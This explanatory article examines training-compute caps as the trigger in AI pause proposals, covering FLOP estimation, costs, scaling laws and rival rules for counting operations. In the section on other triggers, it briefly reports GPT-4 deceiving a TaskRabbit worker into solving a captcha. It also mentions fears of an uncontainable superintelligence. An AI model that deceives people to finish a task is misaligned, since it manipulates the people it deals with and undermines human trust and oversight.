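# Training-compute caps as the trigger in proposals to pause AI

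## Training compute and what a cap on it means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it since 2023 to decide which models to scrutinize. Some groups that want to pause AI development would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. One such group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations.

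### How training works

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly exposing the model to data and adapting its parameters. For a language model, the data are mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The computer compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable.

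Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the first large run, on broad data, and it produces a model that can continue almost any text. Post-training covers all later training of the same model. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants through reinforcement learning. In 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

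Once training ends, the model's parameters no longer change, and people run the model to get answers. This is called inference. Inference also uses computing power, but this use does not count toward a cap on training compute.

### A total and a speed

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip or cluster performs each second. Nvidia's A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Its successor, the H100, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Analysts now give the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents.

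A cap applies to the total computation in a training run, regardless of how long the run takes. If chips average 40% of their top speed, since large training runs always lose time to memory and networks, one H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is as fast as 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. It would need about half an hour if all its chips could work on one run that efficiently.

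### Estimating the total

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with one line of arithmetic:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the guess, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic, so it adds four. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills in its database, sets out this reasoning and also multiplies by the number of passes if the developer goes through the same data more than once. The formula is an approximation that leaves out, for example, some of the work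 of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts. A small routing component sends each token to only a few experts, and the others do no arithmetic on it. The training-compute estimate for these models should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

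DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, makes a good test because its developer published the inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data. So:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all 671 billion parameters in the formula the answer would be 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too high.

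The report also allows a check from the hardware side. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same speed at this kind of arithmetic. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the top speed at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical of large runs, so the two routes agree fairly well. (DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, and against that top speed the share is nearer 17%.)

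Extending the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took only 5,000, which together add less than 5%. DeepSeek estimated the total cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded earlier research and trial runs. The estimate also excluded the training of a DeepSeek R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek-V3 learned to imitate in post-training.

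Most leading developers publish neither parameter counts nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of training. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That would come to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed, and 2.1 × 10^25, which is Epoch AI's estimate, if they ran at a third of it. Where even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Across its database, Epoch AI gives 90% ranges of a factor of three either way for its confident entries and about thirty either way for its speculative ones.

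### What more compute buys

The case for watching training compute rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. They relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, roughly as

loss ≈ E + A / compute^α

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Because α is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar, modest fraction of the error above the floor. The constants hold for a given method and kind of data, and better methods or data lower the whole curve. Within those limits the laws are dependable enough for developers to plan very expensive runs from cheap small ones.

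They do not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats loss as the best available measure of progress and wants developers to agree on limits based on it. Yet he expects "further transformative capabilities" in the next range of loss and says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

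Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what post-training adds. Kaplan makes this point with Anthropic's index of general ability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, lists the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A compute cap therefore depends on both the strong link between compute and loss and the looser link between loss and ability.

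### From 10^22 to 10^27

Each step in the table is ten times as many operations as the one before. The costs are all estimates of the price of renting enough chips at the end of 2026 to perform exactly that many operations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models near this step | Rough cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model from 2020 (8.1 × 10^21, estimate) | $3,500–7,000 |
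| 10^23 | Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator (reported as below 10^23); the smallest Llama 3 model is well above the step (7.2 × 10^23, estimate) | $35,000–70,000 |
| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (1.0 × 10^24, estimate); DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24, calculated above) | $350,000–700,000 |
| 10^25 | Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25, reported by its developer); GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25, estimate) | $3.5–7 million |
| 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, speculative estimate); Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26, estimate) | $35–70 million |
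| 10^27 | No model in Epoch AI's public figures | $350–700 million |

The low end of each cost range starts from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, that 10^25 FLOP cost $10.4 million at 2024 prices. He assumed H100s at $2 an hour running at 40% of their 8-bit speed, and added 50% for bugs and failed runs. The high end comes from DeepSeek's figures, which work out at about $16 million for the same amount of compute, mainly because its chips ran further below their top speed. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If rental prices have fallen to match, the two estimates drop to about $3.5 million and $7 million. Neither estimate includes salaries, data or research.

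The figures at the top of the table are the least certain. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public figures is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but developers rarely publish totals for their newest models, and some may have passed 10^27. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it rises tenfold, or one step of the table, roughly every 17 months.

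The most capable models did not all take the most compute to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment that calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Because McCandlish said only "most", the largest Claude models may have taken more. But he is in a position to know, and his statement suggests that outside estimates for Anthropic's models, such as the speculative one for Claude Opus 4, may be too high.

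### Caps and oversight thresholds

A cap is an amount of training compute above which training is forbidden. An oversight threshold is a lower amount above which developers may train but must meet conditions, such as reporting the run, obtaining a licence or accepting monitoring. The MIRI draft sets a cap at 10^24 FLOP and an oversight threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Runs from the threshold up to the cap need approval and monitoring by the authorities.

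The thresholds in existing law are of the second kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither barred anyone from training a larger model. Training DeepSeek-V3 again from scratch would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold but more than three times MIRI's cap.

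The two kinds of rule also use the compute figure differently. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter", an easy early measurement that identifies models for closer study. Evaluations of the model itself then determine what safeguards it needs. A mistake at the filter leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed review. They call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for its risks, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

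When a cap is the trigger, no later test corrects the initial measurement of training compute. A cap that is too low forbids harmless models, and if it is too high, nobody finds out until the dangerous training has already happened. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They consider a cap that is too high by far the worse mistake, so they accept forbidding harmless models and set their cap below the compute used to train many models already in use.

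## Why pause proposals use compute as the trigger

The best-known call for a pause set no numerical threshold. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest model, about a week earlier. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. But FLI did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so no outsider could have verified whether a new training run exceeded the limit.

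Within days of the letter, FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) answered the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify. The idea of limiting compute came partly from the industry. FLI's letter quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Three weeks after the letter, FLI's *Policymaking In The Pause* recommended, among other measures, that governments regulate organizations' access to computational power.

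### PauseAI's three conditions

PauseAI, a campaign group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, turned FLI's phrase into a test. In the October 2024 version of its proposal for a treaty, PauseAI (2024) would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety. A model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of these conditions:

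- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's.

The version dated 4 February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025) no longer mentions GPT-4. It keeps the first two numbers and replaces the third condition with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold hardly changed. Extracts from PauseAI (2026) show that the proposal had been revised again by April 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

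PauseAI's October 2024 definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" sets a compute limit that GPT-4 itself exceeds. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice that limit.

The conditions can also give different results for the same model, as they do for DeepSeek-V3. It has 671 billion parameters and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it falls below the first two limits, but its developer reported an MMLU score of 88.5%, which is above the third. Because any one condition is enough, the February 2025 wording would have forbidden DeepSeek to train it, if somebody had predicted the score. Before training, an inspector would have had a design, a planned quantity of text and a forecast. The inspector would have allowed the run if the forecast was 85% but stopped it if the forecast was 87%, and nobody could have proved either forecast wrong until the model existed.

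Parameter counts can mislead in the other direction. A mixture-of-experts model could have slightly more than 10^12 parameters but use only 30 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took, yet the first condition would forbid it. A developer can also keep the parameter count low and train on more text. Compute reflects both choices, which is one reason most later proposals dropped the parameter count and kept the FLOP limit.

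PauseAI's definition covers only general systems, so it also requires someone to judge which systems are general, which cannot be done by counting. PauseAI says it does not target narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, and its *Mitigating pause failures* describes the ban as covering "only the largest, general models".

### The case for a number known in advance

MIRI gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Its staff would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers have to train a model before they can test what it can do. MIRI argues that testing may then come too late, because a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, gives a more ordinary reason in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep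 the Future Human*. A company that has built a system at great cost is under enormous pressure to use it, and other people have a motive to leak or steal it.

This step assumes that nobody can forecast capabilities well enough from smaller models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, gives a well-known example. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. At around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for exactly correct answers will show a leap where a more graduated measure would show steady improvement. The institute replies that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. That is fair, but it may still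 be possible to forecast the jump from the smoother measure. Pachocki admits that forecasters have not yet managed to.

Developers can measure some of a model's capabilities before training ends, because they save copies of the model along the way and can test those copies and stop. PauseAI asks for oversight during training runs for this kind of reason. But many abilities appear only with post-training, so a half-trained model can look harmless in tests and still become dangerous later.

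A ban that has to take effect before a model exists needs a trigger that can be known in advance. Training compute qualifies because developers have to plan it. They can calculate the total from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, or estimate how much compute they can use from the number of chips they have reserved and for how long. MIRI adds that developers are less likely to break a compute limit by accident. They know at the start whether a run will cross it, whereas a model might cross a capability limit without anyone intending it.

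A pause also needs a trigger that outsiders can check. Aguirre separates what governments should prohibit, mainly runaway development towards superintelligence, from what they should manage, such as the powerful general systems that already exist. Management can allow for grey areas and case-by-case judgment. For prohibitions, he argues, "definitions should be as crisp as possible", and verification has to be practical between rivals who do not trust each other. Inspectors can count chips and monitor their use, so a total in FLOP is easier to verify than a judgment about how intelligent a system is.

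The last argument for using compute is that it is scarce. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be changed instantly, and Aguirre observes that none of this is true of hardware. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to produce. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a government that wants to control the chips has few companies to monitor.

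The comparison between compute and enriched uranium holds for supply but is weaker for what each can do. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve, whereas physics largely fixes how much enriched uranium a weapon needs. Aguirre accepts this and expects that the limit may have to come down over time, or that compute may become "largely irrelevant" and regulators may have to assess capabilities and risks directly. He also calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and thinks a cap would not prevent a disruptive AGI unless the cap were quite low. He would therefore use a cap only as a backstop against superintelligence, and rely on strict legal liability and licensing for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality.

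The argument from scarcity is weaker for lower caps. Aguirre would start at 10^27 FLOP, and only a handful of companies could afford a run of that size. MIRI estimates that a run at its much lower cap would cost around a million dollars, which thousands of firms and universities could afford. A lower cap gives more protection against dangerous models but is harder to enforce, because there are more organizations to watch and each needs fewer chips.

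### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Heim and Koessler summarize it, Hooker questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. MIRI cites the essay for all three weaknesses it concedes in its own approach: a model with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute, researchers know much less about how compute improves models in post-training and inference than in pre-training, and the rules for counting FLOP are still ambiguous.

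Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as an initial filter, and that such a filter can work even if compute is only loosely related to risk. This is a good defence of existing laws, but not of the proposals from PauseAI and MIRI, which would use the threshold to forbid training.

MIRI's proposed agreement would also prohibit research into better training methods. MIRI argues that compute tracks capability reasonably well "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted". If methods stop improving, the main reason for changes in the relationship between compute and capability goes away. But the cap then depends on a research ban, which is harder to define and enforce than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make their agreement less effective.

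Recent evidence mostly supports Hooker, at least at the top of the scale. According to McCandlish, a regulator who ranked models by compute would put Grok 3, from early 2025, above most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. This is a serious problem for a threshold at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. It is much less serious for a cap at 10^24, because a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP can still be well above the cap.

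### A filter or a ban

Existing laws use compute in the way Heim and Koessler recommend. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have defined the models it covered partly by compute, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in 2025 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework, but the law doesn't restrict which models they may train. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of the law to have effects elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A bill in the US Senate, S. 2938, uses the same figure to define the "advanced" systems it covers. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could change that definition through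 a rule approved by Congress. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, lists compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI".

The Institute for Law and AI shares their view. It calls a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and wants lawmakers to provide a way to update it. Both groups admit that any threshold will be wrong in some cases.

The consequences of a mistake depend on what the threshold triggers. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary work, but if a cap covers one, nobody gets the model. Laws on liability, fraud and product safety still apply to a dangerous model that falls below a reporting threshold, whereas a cap that misses such a model has failed at its only purpose.

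The choice can be written as an inequality. Suppose a government can either forbid a training run or let it go ahead and test the model afterwards. Let p be the probability that the run produces a dangerous model, D the damage such a model would do, and B the benefit of a harmless one. Let q be the probability that the tests miss the danger or come too late. Forbidding the run is then the better choice if

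p × q × D > (1 − p) × B

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless model would be worth $1 billion and a dangerous one would do $10 trillion of damage. If tests miss a dangerous model half the time, a ban is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 in 5,000. If they miss it only one time in a hundred, that chance has to exceed about 1 in 100.

Much of the dispute is about q, and people who agree about everything else can take opposite sides because they have different dangers in mind. Heim and Koessler are concerned with large-scale harms from general-purpose models. Many of these harms arise when people use or misuse a model after its release, so tests before release have a reasonable chance of catching them. MIRI is concerned with a superintelligence that its developers could not contain, and it expects testing after training to fail in that case.

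Nobody knows p either. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison assumes that the cliff exists and suggests that braking would sacrifice little. MIRI does acknowledge that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its proposed agreement reduces B in two ways. People could go on using every existing model, including those above the cap, so the world would lose only further improvements. The agreement also leaves room for exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

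Even so, the cap would prohibit some runs that are hard to describe as dangerous. A company that used DeepSeek-V3's methods to train a new model equal to it would exceed the cap, although anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3. MIRI hopes that unacceptable danger begins somewhere above today's best models but isn't sure how far above, so as a precaution it recommends keeping new models below the level of today's best.

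A ban also gives developers a stronger reason to use compute efficiently than a reporting duty does. A company that only has to report will usually train the larger model and file the report. Under a cap, every developer can build a better model only by getting more out of the permitted compute, so they will all work on that. The relation between compute and capability that researchers measured while compute was freely available may therefore weaken faster once a cap is in force. MIRI's research ban is partly a response to this problem. Without a similar measure, compute would become a less reliable proxy for capability just as the cap came to depend on it.

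PauseAI's proposed ban would allow training to go ahead once someone guarantees that it is safe. This formally provides the way to lift restrictions that Heim and Koessler would require of any precaution based on compute. But PauseAI also says that making AI safe may be impossible, and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

### Triggers other than compute

Some proposals name a danger without specifying how to measure it. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The statement includes conditions for lifting the ban but no way for an inspector to recognize a violation.

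Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar ban into a bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no compute figure. It puts a new federal agency in charge of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which presupposes that somebody has already built one, and MIRI thinks a law comes too late at that point.

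The sponsors do try to act earlier. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development until the new agency has written its rules. It would then require companies to submit plans before they develop a system. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. These characteristics are more closely related to the danger than a count of operations is, but they are much harder to apply as a legal test. OpenAI's documentation from 2023 describes GPT-4, after prompting, tricking a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, so on a loose reading the models of 2023 already met the deception criterion. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and people who face that penalty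 need to know in advance what they may not do, which a FLOP limit would at least make clear.

A second approach makes the pause depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. If one developer finds them, it pauses, and the others pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the problem and met certain safety thresholds.

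The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, combines this idea with a compute threshold. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would carry out this oversight and could order a pause. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the group explains that developers would have to pause only if the institutes found the risks, including loss of control, unacceptable. This avoids banning harmless models, but it works only if the institutes see the danger in time. The Observatory warns that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training.

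Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants the law to slow the leading developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. An official's judgment of risk would trigger the block on training, and a jump in capability would trigger the wait. The stronger model would already exist during the wait, so the plan depends on its developer being able to hold it safely for two or three months.

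A draft bill from Anthropic uses predicted harm as the trigger. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Of all these triggers, predicted harm is the closest to what the public cares about, and probably the hardest to establish before anything has happened. Heim and Koessler found the same trade-off in comparing possible metrics. Risk estimates and capability tests reflect danger better than compute does, but regulators can't obtain them easily or early enough to use as a first filter. Pachocki's suggestion of limits based on loss falls somewhere in between, because developers can predict loss in advance but it doesn't reflect whatever post-training adds.

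Lawmakers could also intervene before training begins. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). Building sites are easy to see, and an inspector would not have to estimate anything about a model. But the moratorium would not restrict how companies use their existing data centres, the largest of which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour.

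## How the proposals count operations

A cap needs counting rules as well as a number, because the same training can be counted in different ways. The total depends on how much an 8-bit multiplication counts compared with a 16-bit one, whether failed attempts count toward the total for the model that succeeded, and whether training in March and training in September count as one run or two. Under a ban, these rules determine whether a developer may train at all.

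*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre, found no standard method for measuring training compute across different model designs and ways of training. It builds on the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the subject, which reflects a consensus among several leading developers.

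Different estimation methods usually change a model's operation count by less than a factor of two. The number format can change it by a factor of two to four in common cases, and the rules about which computation to include can change it by a factor of ten or more.

### Number formats

Chips store decimal numbers in a fixed number of bits. More bits make a number more precise but slower to process. Erben and colleagues report that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. In 2025 they described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8-bit training as promising.

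A draft treaty from 2023 would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rate for converting other formats. Taken literally, this definition would exclude 8-bit operations. Under a more sensible reading, operations would be converted by their number of bits, so four 8-bit operations would count as one FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose a stricter rule for the MIRI draft. They count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number in the format used, whichever is higher. They give no conversion rate for operations either, but their measure of chip speed multiplies operations by bit length, so a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two 16-bit operations. Using fewer than 16 bits would not reduce a developer's count, while using more would increase it.

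A proposal from July 2023 gives each multiplication a weight in "standard FLOP": 0.7 for 4-bit numbers, 1.0 for 8-bit, 1.2 for 16-bit, 1.3 for 32-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. The weights are open to negotiation, but ideally they would rest on evidence, such as how well models predict text when their training differs only in number format. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to measure compute for the AI Act, use the simplest rule and count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

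The table applies each rule to a training run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Results are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so any result above 1 exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | 4-bit run | 8-bit run | 16-bit run | 32-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations, converted by number of bits | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| 16-bit equivalent or raw total, whichever is higher (Scher and colleagues) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
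| Weighted "standard FLOP" | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| All operations equal (European Commission) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If DeepSeek's whole run had used 8-bit numbers, it would have been legal under the 32-bit rule but more than three times over the cap under MIRI's rule. The run mixed number formats, so whether it would have been legal under the 32-bit rule depends on the mix.

Converting by bits makes an hour on a chip at full speed count the same in every format, so an inspector could work from chip-hours without knowing which format the developer used. But this measures how hard the chips worked, while a cap is supposed to track what the model learned. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If the same holds at lower precisions, converting by bits lets developers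 get almost twice as much useful training under the cap each time they halve the bits. MIRI's rule prevents this. The rule also counts 32-bit operations extra, which has less justification but would have little effect on developers if they already train in 16 bits or fewer.

Some experimental designs reduce precision to a single bit. BitNet, for example, replaces most multiplications with additions and simple binary operations. Erben and colleagues calculate that the 6 in the usual formula for training compute could fall to about 0.16 for such a model, a 38-fold reduction. They derive this from the energy each operation uses, which is questionable, because an addition is still an operation, however little energy it uses. The method is also hard to reconcile with their advice to count all formats equally. Still, a cap needs to specify whether it covers arithmetic that isn't floating-point.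 The US executive order of 2023 did so by referring to "integer or floating-point operations", and MIRI's raw total appears to include both.

### What belongs to a run

MIRI defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters through gradient-based or other methods of search and learning. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model learns by playing against itself), and large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each step may change the model.

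This definition covers nearly every way of training a model, but it doesn't settle how much of the surrounding computation counts as training. The question used to matter little. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now rely much more on generated data, on reward models that score a model's answers, and on post-training for reasoning. These can use a lot of compute, but regulators often leave them out of the count.

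AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go through self-play, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations before each move, but only about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training step would give a total more than 500 times too low. Erben and colleagues would count the search as well, because the positions it produced depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model. MIRI explicitly mentions self-play, which suggests that it would also count the search.

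Reinforcement learning on language models raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The model writes several answers, and developers may train it on only some of them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If developers keep one answer in ten, each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce, including the discarded answers, and 6 to learn from, so the full count is more than four times the count for learning alone. If a model uses a fifth of its counted compute for this kind of learning, also counting the operations used to write all the answers would raise its total by two-thirds.

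The European Commission wants developers to count all the compute used to generate synthetic data that are not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell them from other public data. Erben and colleagues would exempt all synthetic data that another model could reuse, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

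### Failed and discarded trials

Developers often try many designs and settings before they settle on a model, and they rarely publish how much compute the trials used. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. The version it keeps used a fifth of the compute allowed under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but the ten versions together used twice the cap.

Under Aguirre's definition of training compute, the total depends on whether a person or a program chose the winner. The definition, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, starts from a "compute causal graph" of every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. The graph stops where a human has significantly changed the input, and trials that developers discard on the basis of human judgment do not count. If a person picked the winner, the team's total would therefore be 2 × 10^23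 FLOP. If a program picked it automatically, the total would be 2 × 10^24, because the nine losing versions would apparently stay in the graph, since a different score for any of them could have changed which model survived. The final model could be identical in both cases, so an inspector would have to find out whether a person really made the choice or just approved a program's ranking.

Under MIRI's definition, ten trials in a single automated search would probably count together and exceed the cap. But MIRI doesn't define "large-scale", and a series of separate experiments over several months might not count as one search.

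The European Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it. This exempts exploratory research and failed attempts to generate synthetic data, if the developer discards the results. Rejected samples from a successful experiment still count. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches of development, which they compare to insights from earlier research.

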